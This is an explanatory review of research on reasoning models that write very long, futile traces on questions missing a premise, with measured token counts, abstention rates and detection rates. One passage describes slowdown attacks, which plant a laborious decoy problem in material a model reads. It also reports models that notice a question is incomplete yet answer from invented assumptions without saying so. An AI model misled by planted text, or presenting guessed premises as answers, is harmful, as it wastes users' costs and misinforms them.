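# Runaway reasoning on ill-posed questions, and slowdown attacks on reasoning models

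## What is an ill-posed question, and what is runaway reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but on questions that have no answer it often only makes the response longer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, "What is the value of a?" without telling it anything about a. The model wrote thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) over several minutes, then answered 2.

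A question is ill-posed when the information given does not determine exactly one valid answer. Runaway reasoning is the long, futile text that a reasoning model writes in response to such a question. "What is the value of a?" is a toy example, but people often ask incomplete questions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where users leave out symptoms, test results or the drugs they have taken and still want concrete advice. In medicine, an answer based on an invented premise can do more harm than no answer.

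### How reasoning models work, and what a long trace costs

A language model generates tokens one at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. The reasoning trace is everything the model writes before its answer. Companies often hide the trace from users, but the model still has to generate it, so a longer trace means a longer wait. It also costs more, because providers usually charge by the token and count hidden reasoning as output. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a 200-token reply costs a fifth of a cent and a 5,000-token reply costs five cents. The difference would matter little to most individual users, but a company handling a million such questions a day would pay $50,000 instead of $2,000.

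Models learn to write long traces during training. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, the developer then typically trains the model on example responses so that it follows instructions, optimises it on human feedback and, more recently, optimises it on a reward that a machine can verify. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer (against a reference answer in mathematics, or by running tests on code), and training makes the kind of response that earned a reward more likely. The basic version of the method does not grade the reasoning that leads to the answer.

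Much of the research on ill-posed questions uses one algorithm for this stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and GRPO scores each of them against the others. If a response earns reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then its "advantage" is

A = (r − μ) / σ

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose the model writes eight responses, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model by clipping the ratio between a response's new and old probability. Many versions add a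 penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, note that the reward typically depends on final accuracy alone. Within one group, a correct response of 300 tokens then gets the same advantage as a correct response of 9,000. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

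Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's responses, is a cheaper way to get a reasoning model. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which Kirichenko and colleagues tested, is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B after training on R1's output. Fan and colleagues suspect that a distilled model picks up the original model's long-windedness along with its reasoning skill.

### The definition of a missing-premise question

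The simplest way to make an ill-posed question is to take a good one and leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Fan and colleagues put this in set notation. Let Q be a question and P the premises that come with it, and let F(P, Q) be the set of valid answers that those premises allow. Now remove one premise and call the remainder P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

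where the bars stand for the number of members in the set. In words, the complete question had exactly one answer and the incomplete one does not.

In one of their word problems, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the task is to find the original price. If the problem states a discount of 25%, then $19.50 is three quarters of the original price, so the original price is $26 and F has only that member. Without the discount, the original price could equally be, for example, $26, $39 (half off) or about $24.38 (a fifth off). R1 received the version without the discount. It wrote more than thirty paragraphs, repeatedly stating that the price could not be determined from this information, and then assumed a discount of 25% and answered $26. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training, responded with the formula in a few lines and a request for the discount.

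"What is the value of a?" fits the definition too, once one imagines the line "a = 5" that would have completed it.

Fan and colleagues define F by logical entailment, so an answer belongs to the set only if the premises prove it. Read strictly, this makes F empty for Kyle's problem without the discount, because the premises don't prove any price. If F instead contains every answer consistent with the premises, it has infinitely many members. The problem is ill-posed on both readings, since F does not have exactly one member in either case. But the consistency reading is more useful because it separates a gap in the premises from a contradiction. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) uses this reading, calling a task inconsistent if no assignment of the unknowns satisfies all the constraints, and underdetermined if several incompatible assignments do. The distinction matters less for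 the model's behaviour. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) prescribes abstention in both cases, because committing to any single answer would be unjustified.

Abstention, in this literature, is a final response that declines to give a definite answer, says what is missing or asks for it.

### Kinds of unanswerable input

A missing premise is only one reason a question can lack an answer, and the best reply depends on the reason.

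| Kind | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | A vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should the dog get? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Contradiction | A class of 20 pupils consists of 12 girls and 11 boys. What share are girls? | Point out that 12 and 11 make 23, and calculate nothing until the user has settled which figure is wrong |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Correct the premise: leopards have no wings |
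| Unclear intent | Who is the richest club in the championship? | Ask which championship, or answer separately for each likely one |
| Unknown answer | Which stock will perform best in 2030? | Say that nobody can know this yet |
| Impossible task | Combine 1, 1, 1 and 1 by ordinary arithmetic to make 24 | State that no solution exists and show why |

The dog and leopard examples come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who gathered over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Their collection also includes matters of opinion and questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training. They acknowledge that their categories overlap and don't cover every case. The football question is the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), and the stocks question is adapted from *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024).

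When a question is missing a premise, the right reply is to ask for more information, because that information would settle the matter. Asking is pointless when the answer is unknown, since no detail the user could add would help. A false premise needs a different reply. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of questions people asked online under mistaken assumptions, follows an older argument from linguistics that such questions have no direct answer and that the adequate reply is to deny the assumption. "I don't know whether winged leopards are faster" would be a poor reply because it declines to answer without denying that winged leopards exist.

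Even in school mathematics, questions can be ill-posed in different ways. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) pairs 2,600 unanswerable word problems with 2,600 answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable problems lack a needed number. Others give a vague range, include a negative quantity of objects, ask about something the text never mentions, or end without asking a question.

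Impossible tasks are a borderline case. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a collection of them for *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, including number puzzles like the one in the table and mazes with an obstacle at a junction that every route has to cross. They used exhaustive search and similar methods to confirm that the puzzles have no solution. "There is no solution" is then a definite, checkable answer, so it counts as abstention only in a loose sense. A long trace isn't necessarily wasteful either, because ruling out every combination of four numbers takes work, whereas no amount of work will reveal the dog's weight.

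Peng and colleagues also distinguish a problem with no solution from one that is too hard for the model. A model that gives up on a difficult but sound problem may be judging its own limits well, but it has not found a fault in the question. Peng and colleagues complain that current models often confuse the two, so they treat a contradiction as a sign of difficulty and keep reasoning. Safety refusals are a separate case. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) sort the reasons for abstaining by whether they lie in the question, as ill-posedness does, in the model's knowledge, or in human values.

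### Overthinking, runaway reasoning and slowdown attacks

Runaway reasoning is only one kind of overlong trace. Researchers have mostly used the word "overthinking" for another kind, wasted effort on easy questions that do have an answer. For example, Fan and colleagues note that a reasoning model may spend hundreds of tokens adding 2 and 3. It gets the right answer but uses far more tokens than it needs.

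Runaway reasoning starts from a question that cannot be answered as it stands, so the additional tokens cannot lead to a correct answer. Fan and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from overthinking because reasoning models, which already write too much on intact school problems, write two to four times more when a premise is missing. In an experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, by contrast, people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones.

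In a slowdown attack, an attacker designs an input to make a model use far more tokens than the task needs. One method is to plant a decoy problem in a web page or other material that the model reads. The decoy is solvable but laborious, and unrelated to what the user asked. The user's question may be well-posed, and the model may still answer it correctly.

Because of these differences, each problem needs its own comparison. To measure overthinking, one compares a reasoning trace with a shorter one that reaches the same correct answer. For runaway reasoning, the natural comparison is the same question with its premise restored, and for an attack, it is the same request without the planted text. The problems may also need different remedies. Training a model to decline ill-posed questions would not obviously make it decline a decoy problem, because the decoy is well-posed. The categories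 can overlap, since an attacker can plant a question that has no answer.

### The three measures

*Trace length* is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. Studies differ in how they count it. Fan and colleagues report response length, which includes both the reasoning and the final answer. They count with each open model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a thousand tokens may be a slightly different amount of text for each model. Many experiments also limit the number of tokens. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens of reasoning by default, and Tsvilodub and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens in total. A limit cuts runaway traces short, so averages measured under a low limit will understate the problem.

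*Abstention rate* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Another language model usually judges whether a response counts as abstention, and the rules differ between papers. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response. For their questions about bare formulas, they told it to treat a formula with variables as an answer rather than an abstention. A model that responded to "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" with ln(a + b) would therefore have failed, which seems harsh. Kirichenko and colleagues were more lenient and counted caveats and partial answers as abstention; their judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. A reply such as "$26, if the discount was 25%" could easily pass under Kirichenko and colleagues' rules and fail under Fan and colleagues', so abstention rates from different papers may not be directly comparable.

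A high abstention rate also proves little by itself, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. Careful studies therefore include well-posed questions as controls. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), which tests reasoning about text in images, includes answerable tasks and reports how often a model wrongly objects to them.

The *amplification factor* of an attack is the number of tokens a model uses on a request under attack divided by the number it uses on the same request without the attack. If a request normally takes 600 tokens and takes 6,000 with a decoy problem in the source material, the factor is 10. A factor of 1 means that the attack did not change token use. Because the factor is a ratio, it can mislead about cost. A factor of 20 on a request that normally takes 100 tokens adds 1,900 tokens, while a factor of 3 on one that normally takes 10,000 adds 20,000.

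## How much longer do models reason when a question has no answer?

Since Fan and colleagues reported their two- to fourfold increase in April 2025, tests with other models and instructions have mostly found smaller increases. The size of the increase depends on what is wrong with the question and on whether the prompt warns that the question might be flawed.

### Deleting a number from a school problem

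Fan and colleagues made four sets of unanswerable questions. The simplest has 50 program-generated formulas, such as ln(a + b), each with at least one variable that has no assigned value. They made a second set of 300 from SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems, by pairing each story with a question from a different story, so that a problem about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. The other two sets look more like something a user might type by mistake. For one, they took problems with two or three numerical facts from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, deleted one fact at random and discarded any problems that were still solvable, leaving 582. For the other, they picked 58 competition problems by hand from MATH 500 and removed a necessary premise from each. Only the GSM8K and MATH questions have intact originals to compare with.

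Seven reasoning models and five ordinary ones received these questions with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and no hint that anything might be missing. GPT-4o, one of the twelve, judged which responses abstained. The newest of these models came out in March 2025, and most of their makers have since released several generations of successors.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, premise removed | Ratio | Abstention rate, premise removed | MATH, intact | MATH, premise removed | Ratio |
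|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% | 3,200 | 7,268 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% | – | 9,876 | – |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% | 1,553 | 3,772 | 2.4 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% | 2,502 | 4,189 | 1.7 |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0% | 1,913 | 2,193 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% | 472 | 487 | 1.0 |
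| Gemini 1.5 (ordinary) | 156 | 103 | 0.7 | 54.5% | 502 | 568 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% | 1,114 | 525 | 0.5 |

The lengths are average tokens per response, and the abstention rates are for GSM8K. On GSM8K, every reasoning model wrote more after the deletion, while the ordinary models wrote about the same or less. R1 averaged slightly more tokens on the altered grade-school problems than on intact competition problems.

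The ratios are lower on MATH, where the intact problems already take long traces, but R1 still added about 4,100 tokens, twice as many as on GSM8K. The published abstention rates for MATH are all multiples of 1/52, so the results seem to cover only 52 problems rather than 58.

Some of the published lengths look like copying errors. S1.1-32B and QwQ-32B have identical averages on intact questions (1,896 tokens on GSM8K and 5,037 on MATH), which is very unlikely for two different reasoning models. Fan and colleagues write elsewhere that QwQ took about 1,800 tokens on intact GSM8K problems, so S1.1's figures are probably the wrong ones, and its ratios are best ignored. The distilled model's length on intact MATH problems is also doubtful because it exactly matches R1's figure for broken GSM8K problems (3,246), which is the reason for the dashes.

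The formulas and the mismatched stories have no intact counterparts, but the reasoning models still used far more tokens on them than GPT-4o did. On a formula, R1 averaged 4,757 tokens and the distilled model 12,911, against 338 for GPT-4o. These long traces did not always end in an invented answer. On the mismatched stories, R1 correctly abstained 84.3% of the time and averaged 1,996 tokens, while GPT-4o abstained 96.3% of the time and averaged 122, about a sixteenth as many.

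Much of the additional text consists of guesses and second thoughts. On broken GSM8K problems, R1 wrote "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about 4 on intact ones, and "alternatively" 17 times, compared with fewer than 2. Fan and colleagues also argue that the models repeat themselves. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the steps within S1.1's longer responses had an average similarity of 0.50 for broken questions and 0.45 for intact ones. This difference is small, and the word counts are better evidence.

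### When the model asks for the missing fact

A model could avoid the extra tokens by asking the user for the missing number. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models that ask also stop sooner. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to remove a premise from each of 823 problems, drawn from MATH 500 and the harder Omni-MATH, and the question itself from another 488. R1 also did a first check of the results. Three doctoral students then reviewed 128 of them and disagreed with R1 on five.

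Five reasoning models received every problem in two forms, once alone and once with a note that the model should begin its response with a clarification question if it needed information. The table gives the results for the MATH 500 problems with a missing premise. Each length is divided by the same model's average length on intact problems with the same prompt.

| Model | Bare: asked | Length if it asked | Length if it didn't | Invited: asked | Length if it asked | Length if it didn't |
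|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 2.35 | 2.15 | 49% | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 22% | 1.81 | 1.49 | 52% | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| o3-mini | 27% | 1.43 | 2.63 | 51% | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Grok 3 mini | 34% | 1.14 | 1.27 | 56% | 0.49 | 1.52 |
| Claude 3.7 | 34% | 0.66 | 1.42 | 53% | 0.42 | 2.07 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking the user a question is efficient. When the models were invited to ask, all five wrote much shorter traces when they ended in a question than when they ended in an answer. Without the invitation, this was true of only three. R1 and Qwen3-Plus wrote longer traces when they asked than when they didn't, on both problem collections, apparently because they asked only after long attempts to solve the problem themselves.

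The short traces do not prove that asking saves effort, because the model chose when to ask. It may have asked mainly where the gap was obvious, which would also explain why those traces were short.

Weighting the two outcomes by their frequency gives an overall figure that does not depend on this choice. On bare problems, a missing premise multiplied the average trace length by about 2.2 for R1, 2.3 for o3-mini, 1.6 for Qwen3-Plus, and 1.2 for Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7. Adding the invitation to the prompt lowered the factor to about 1.4 for R1, 1.5 for o3-mini, 1.1 for Qwen3-Plus and 0.9 for Grok 3 mini, but left it at about 1.2 for Claude 3.7.

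Deleting the question instead of a premise had little effect on reasoning length. A model might see only "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." When models did not ask what the user wanted, their traces were 0.7 to 1.3 times as long as on intact problems, depending on the model and prompt. According to Huang and colleagues, the models usually made up a goal and tended to choose one they could reach quickly. In these tests, the long traces came when the model had a definite quantity to find but no way to find it.

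Other faults in a question can also lengthen responses. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that reasoning models often gave redundant or invalid responses to the simple but misleading tasks in DNA Bench (Hashemi et al., 2025).

### A weaker effect in 2026, and a comparison with people

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models, all small by current standards (4 to 32 billion parameters). They drew 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are GSM8K problems with one variable removed. They went further than the invitation in the previous experiment, warning the model in the prompt that the task might lack information and telling it to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it detected that anything was missing.

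The lengthening was modest under these conditions. They state without qualification in their abstract that models reason longer on unanswerable questions, but their analysis gives this only an 85% posterior probability, meaning the probability given their data and statistical model. Researchers usually want at least 95% before they treat an effect as established. The ordinary versions of the same models showed no credible difference in length.

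The averages for the four models that were later retrained look more reliable. These models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a 20% increase, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Both results can be right, because the 85% figure seems to come from comparing whole-model averages, and models differ so much in their usual length that a 20% shift is hard to detect among seven.

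The gap widened when the models were told that the task was very important and asked to reason in detail. The 4-billion-parameter models then used 293 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 more on answerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran the experiment with people. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant was given six questions from a pool of 24, half of them unanswerable. For each question, participants pressed a button to say whether it had a definitive answer, then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing. There was no credible difference in the time they took on the two kinds of question. On the mathematics problems, participants were if anything quicker when there was no answer.

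Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated a 3% difference in people's response times, with a 95% interval from 13% less to 21% more (0.03 on the log scale they analysed, from −0.14 to 0.19). This rules out an increase in people as large as the doubling or tripling that Fan and colleagues saw in models, but the study could easily have missed a difference of 10%. The instructions also told participants that some tasks had no definitive answer and showed an example. This makes the comparison with the models fairer, because their prompt contained a similar warning, but the result is weak evidence of how long people would puzzle over a broken question that they did not expect. Seconds are also only a rough counterpart to tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues treat the human data as a reference point and make no claims from it about the nature of human reasoning.

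### Contradictions, impossible puzzles and very hard problems

None of these three experiments reports trace lengths for contradictory premises separately. Peng, Chen and colleagues complain that models mistake a contradiction for difficulty and keep reasoning, which suggests that such questions would lengthen traces too, but not by how much.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, accidentally tested reasoning models on impossible puzzles. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle and increased the size step by step. In one, the river crossing, several actors, each with an agent, must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for larger groups. The researchers reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero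 beyond a certain size in all four puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, and argued that models had received zeros for correctly recognising unsolvable problems. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds k people and k is 4 or more. If k is 3 or less, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross, which means three pairs in a boat for two and five in a boat for three. Its river-crossing experiment uses only solvable sizes.

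The critics are right about the scoring, since no sequence of moves could have earned a mark on the impossible sizes. But the impossible sizes do not explain the collapse in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which Shojaee and colleagues note can be solved in 11 moves. Accuracy also collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi and the other two puzzles, all of which always have a solution. To show that a model recognised the impossibility, one would have to read its responses, because a score of zero is not enough.

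The results on length are the opposite of those for missing premises. Traces grew with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapse, then became shorter, although the models mostly remained well below their token limits. The drop was steepest in o3-mini, whose responses had become nearly four times as long when Fan and colleagues deleted a number. We cannot conclude from this experiment that impossibility shortens traces, because the impossible river crossings were also larger than crossings that models were already failing. Six pairs with a four-person boat would have been a better control, since that puzzle is solvable and about the same size.

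Difficulty alone also lengthens traces, up to a point. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) reports that models spend more tokens on harder questions. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used reasoning tokens in proportion to problem size on tasks that require step-by-step work, and it solved nearly all of the problems. On some easier tasks, which models could solve without reasoning, larger problems did not take more tokens. A reasoning model should adjust its effort this way, so a long trace alone does not indicate that a question is ill-posed.

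Wrong answers also come with long traces. *BARREL* (2025) compared traces on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and found that most of the five models tested wrote significantly more when they got the answer wrong. The gap was largest for QwQ-32B, whose traces were 136.5% longer, or about 2.4 times the length. That is close to the increase a missing premise caused in R1. The usual baseline is an intact problem that the model normally solves, so it may overstate the effect of the missing premise itself. Comparing a broken question with an intact one that the model gets wrong would better show how much length the missing premise adds beyond that of an ordinary wrong answer.

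None of the three experiments on missing information included a 2026 flagship model. The nearest figures for such models come from very hard mathematics, where correct solutions are rare and some models write less as problems get harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into levels from 0, the easiest, to 3. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at level 0 and 73,900 at level 3, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 79,100 to 54,800, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. The simplest interpretation, according to the study, is that the models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner. They may not give up as readily on the problem about Kyle's book without the discount, because a research problem looks hard from the start, whereas a school problem with a missing number looks as though it should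 have an easy answer.

### Limits of these experiments

Token limits probably didn't lower the measured averages much for the four small models that Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained, since those averages were far below the cap of 10,000 tokens. Such a limit would matter for a model like the R1-distilled Qwen, whose responses to the formulas averaged 12,911 tokens. An average also doesn't show whether most traces grow somewhat or a few grow enormously, a difference that matters to a company paying for the tokens.

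How a model picks its next token could also matter. Fan and colleagues made the open models choose the most likely token every time, which can cause a model to get stuck repeating itself and may have inflated the figures for R1 and the distilled models. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the OpenAI models ran with their default settings and o3-mini had one of the largest increases. Huang and colleagues also used a deterministic setting and report no significant differences when they allowed random variation.

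All of these experiments rely heavily on questions that researchers or models deliberately made unanswerable. Many come from well-known test collections, so a model may have seen the originals in training and may therefore keep looking for an answer. Deliberate deletion also leaves an otherwise complete exam question with one fact missing, while real users leave out facts in the middle of a conversation, often several at once. The type of alteration matters too, since R1 abstained on 84.3% of the swapped SVAMP questions but on only 16.5% of the GSM8K problems.

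Errors by the judging model affect the abstention rates but not the token counts, so most of the length results are unaffected. They can affect the comparison between traces with a request for information and traces without one. For bare problems, Huang and colleagues had R1 decide whether a response contained such a request, and each mistake would put a trace in the wrong group. With the invitation, they only had to look for the word "clarification", which is more reliable.

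Prompts are probably the biggest reason the results differ. R1 wrote 2.6 times as much on broken GSM8K problems when given no warning, while four small models wrote 1.2 times as much on a mixed set of questions when given a warning and an instruction to stop. The models and questions also differ, so the prompt can't explain the whole gap, but the drop that followed Huang and colleagues' invitation, with the same models and problems, suggests that it explains a good part. People who accidentally leave a fact out of a question will rarely add such a warning, so the results without one are the better guide for them.

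## Do models notice that the question is broken?

A model that answers $26 to the problem about Kyle's book has either overlooked the missing discount or noticed the gap and answered anyway. Both count as the same failure in the abstention rate, but a model that overlooks gaps has to learn to check for them, and one that notices them has to learn to stop. To tell the two apart, researchers check the reasoning trace for detection, meaning a statement that the question lacks information or cannot be answered.

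### Early doubts

Fan and colleagues split the traces of four open reasoning models into steps at every blank line. They showed GPT-4o one step at a time and asked whether the step expressed doubt because the answer depended on some unstated condition. They ran this check three times because GPT-4o's classifications were not very stable. On the GSM8K problems with a deleted number, R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its traces but abstained on only 16.5% of the problems. The first doubt came at step 2 on average, and the responses averaged 54 steps, so R1 typically wrote about fifty more steps after first questioning the problem.

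The other three models expressed doubt in 83.3% to 100% of their traces on the same problems. All four expressed doubt in every trace on the bare formulas, yet R1 abstained on 6% of the formulas and QwQ-32B on none. The strict scoring of formula answers partly explains these low abstention rates.

This method may overcount doubt. A trace counts as suspicious if GPT-4o flags any of its steps, so a long trace offers many chances for a mistake. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of steps, about two-thirds of 54-step traces with no real doubt would still count as suspicious. But random mistakes would fall anywhere in a trace, and the first flags came near the beginning, so random mistakes cannot explain most of the result.

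Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that, on unanswerable questions, reasoning models identified the gap within about the first quarter of the trace. They measured this by having a Qwen model label whether each sentence stated that information was missing. The reasoning models then kept writing, despite instructions in the prompt to stop as soon as they found a gap.

The figure of a quarter may be too low. On about 700 sentences that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the Qwen judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, which is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of sentence. If it was equally reliable on both, it wrongly flagged about one ordinary sentence in eight. At that rate, the first flag in a trace of several dozen sentences would often come before the model had noticed anything.

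### The detection-to-abstention gap

Gu and colleagues, who went on to train models to judge whether a question is answerable before solving it, measured noticing and abstaining separately. For each of n unanswerable questions, let D be 1 if the model's trace acknowledges the missing information and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if its final answer abstains and 0 if not. Then

detection rate = ΣD / n

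overall abstention rate = ΣA / n

abstention given detection = Σ(D × A) / ΣD

The detection-to-abstention gap is the difference between the first two rates. Gu and colleagues calculate abstention given detection by dividing the overall abstention rate by the detection rate, which is exact if a model never abstains without detecting the problem. To check this, five annotators read 200 abstaining responses and found that every one identified the missing condition.

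Before additional training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, so it abstained in 41.1% of the cases it detected (18.6 / 45.3). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the problem in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%, or 39.9% of the cases it detected. Both models therefore answered about three in five of the questions they had detected as incomplete.

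The same division is valid for Fan and colleagues' GSM8K results if their models never abstained without first expressing doubt. The table shows the results for three of their models and the two models above.

| Model | Questions | Overlooked the gap | Noticed it but answered | Abstained | Abstention given detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 4.5% | 79.0% | 16.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | GSM8K | 16.7% | 58.7% | 24.6% | 30% |
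| S1.1-32B | GSM8K | 0% | 84.0% | 16.0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Mixed | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Mixed | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% | 40% |

The two experiments found different failures to be more common. On GSM8K, R1 expressed doubt in about 95% of the cases where it failed to abstain. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the models overlooked the gap in 60% to 67% of such cases.

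Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Gu and colleagues combined altered mathematics problems with questions on history, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis, where it can take subject knowledge to see what is missing. Their judge also gave a single verdict on each whole response, so mistakes could not accumulate over dozens of steps. Its instructions stated that the question lacked necessary information, which could have made it more likely to credit a model with noticing, but it agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 300 responses. Gu and colleagues' detection rates are probably more reliable, though they did not retrain R1 itself, which may notice more than the smaller related models.

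Gu and colleagues give an example of a model proceeding despite missing information. The question asks for the probability that all three distances between some points are less than a circle's radius, but doesn't explain how to choose the points or measure the distances. The model quickly assumed the standard contest version of the problem and started calculating. Its uncertainty about the next token averaged 0.26 nats, roughly that of a choice between 1.3 equally likely tokens. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many similar problems and confidently filled in the missing premises.

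They also compared several closed and open models that they call frontier models. These solved most of the well-posed questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the underspecified ones. The abstention rates alone do not show how often the models noticed the problem and still failed to abstain.

### What fills the rest of the trace

Fan and colleagues identified five recurring patterns in one of S1.1's traces. The model reread the question, recalled background knowledge, proposed assumptions, doubted its own reasoning and paused to check earlier steps.

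R1's trace on Kyle's book contains most of these. It begins with the idea that "last year's" best-seller might be on sale. The second paragraph contains the observation that the problem gives no discount, followed by the question of how anyone could calculate the original price without one. The trace then covers sales tax, the suspicion that the problem is incomplete, and the conclusion that the original price is impossible to determine.

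R1 could have stopped there and asked for the discount. Instead, it suggests a standard discount of 25%, notes that the problem does not mention one, and considers whether an earlier part of the exercise did. It then considers whether this is a trick question and the original price is also $19.50. It rereads the problem, calls the original price P and tries a 20% discount as an example, but still lacks the actual percentage. About two dozen paragraphs later, it is discussing countries where prices include tax. It eventually settles on $26 as the most plausible answer and notes that this rests on an assumption. The final answer to the user describes a 25% discount as a common assumption but omits R1's earlier finding that the price was impossible to determine.

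Fan and colleagues' word counts suggest that this mixture of guesses and objections is typical. R1's responses had 2.6 times as many steps on broken problems as on intact ones, so most words would appear more often anyway. Dividing the counts by the number of steps removes that effect.

| Word | Per response, intact | Per response, broken | Per step, intact | Per step, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
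| perhaps, maybe, might | 4.3 | 44.7 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| but | 7.3 | 49.4 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| alternatively | 1.7 | 16.9 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| wait | 3.5 | 14.4 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| check | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Per step, R1 guessed about four times as often on broken problems and used the word "check" less often. A model can check its work without using that word, but the extra text seems to consist more of new guesses and objections than of verification.

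The guesses can be far-fetched when there is no typical value to use. When S1.1 was asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, it counted the letters in "gamma" and considered the position of Ξ in the Greek alphabet. After more than seventy paragraphs, it read the symbols as the Greek numerals 3 and 60 and answered 63.

Tsvilodub and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small qualitative analysis of wrong answers. The models tended to estimate a missing number, such as a typical number of students on a campus. People who answered an unanswerable question sometimes relied on their own circumstances instead, for example by naming their country's prime minister when the question did not mention a country.

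The slightly higher similarity between steps on broken questions is weak evidence of repetition. Fan and colleagues included only responses with more than 50 steps, but S1.1 averaged 29 steps on intact problems, so the comparison group consists of unusually long responses to solvable problems. They also interpret the lower variation in similarity on broken questions as a sign of redundancy, but this difference could arise if fewer responses to intact problems were long enough to include. They averaged the scores over responses, and an average over fewer responses fluctuates more.

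### Doubt as a habit of phrasing

A reasoning model might write "maybe the problem is incomplete" about any problem. If R1 voiced this suspicion on half of all sound questions, its 95.5% rate on broken ones would be much weaker evidence that it notices the flaw. Fan and colleagues report no suspicion rate for sound questions, so their experiment cannot rule out this possibility.

Some of the difference in how often the models suspect a broken question may reflect how freely they hedge. On intact GSM8K problems, the distilled Qwen used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" 0.4 times per response, R1 4.3 times, S1.1 7.8 times and QwQ 12.4 times. Their suspicion rates on broken problems follow nearly the same order, at 83.3%, 95.5%, 100% and 99.6% respectively, but four models are too few to establish a relationship.

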